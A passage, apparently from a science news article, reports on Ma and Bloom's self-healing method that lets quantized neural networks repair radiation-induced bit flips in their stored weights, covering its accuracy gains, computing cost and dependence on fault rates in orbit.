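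Training accounts for part of the benefit. In a finished network, the repair reduced the excess error by 23% on average compared with switching it off. The complete method reduced the excess error by 14% compared with a separate network trained only to tolerate faults, and it gave no gain on one of the six tasks. The repair mostly catches flips in the sign bit and misses most flips in the next bit down, which cause nearly a third of the damage from single flips.

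The method also loses much of the efficiency of quantization. Ma and Bloom calculate that a typical layer needs 2 to 2.5 times as many multiplications if the software repairs the stored weights once every 256 runs, a schedule they did not test. Without faults, error rose by a median of 0.3%, but by 11.8% in the network that predicts when boiling water stops cooling a reactor's fuel.

Whether self-healing is worthwhile depends on how often bits flip. Ma and Bloom assume one flip per million bits per day in low Earth orbit. At that rate, the error of the reactor network, the most fragile of the six, would rise by 5% after 1.7 years without protection and after 6 years with self-healing, relative to each version's own fault-free error. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a rate 2,000 times lower for the same orbits, possibly for a more resistant type of memory. At their rate, even the unprotected network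 would take more than 3,000 years to reach a 5% rise.
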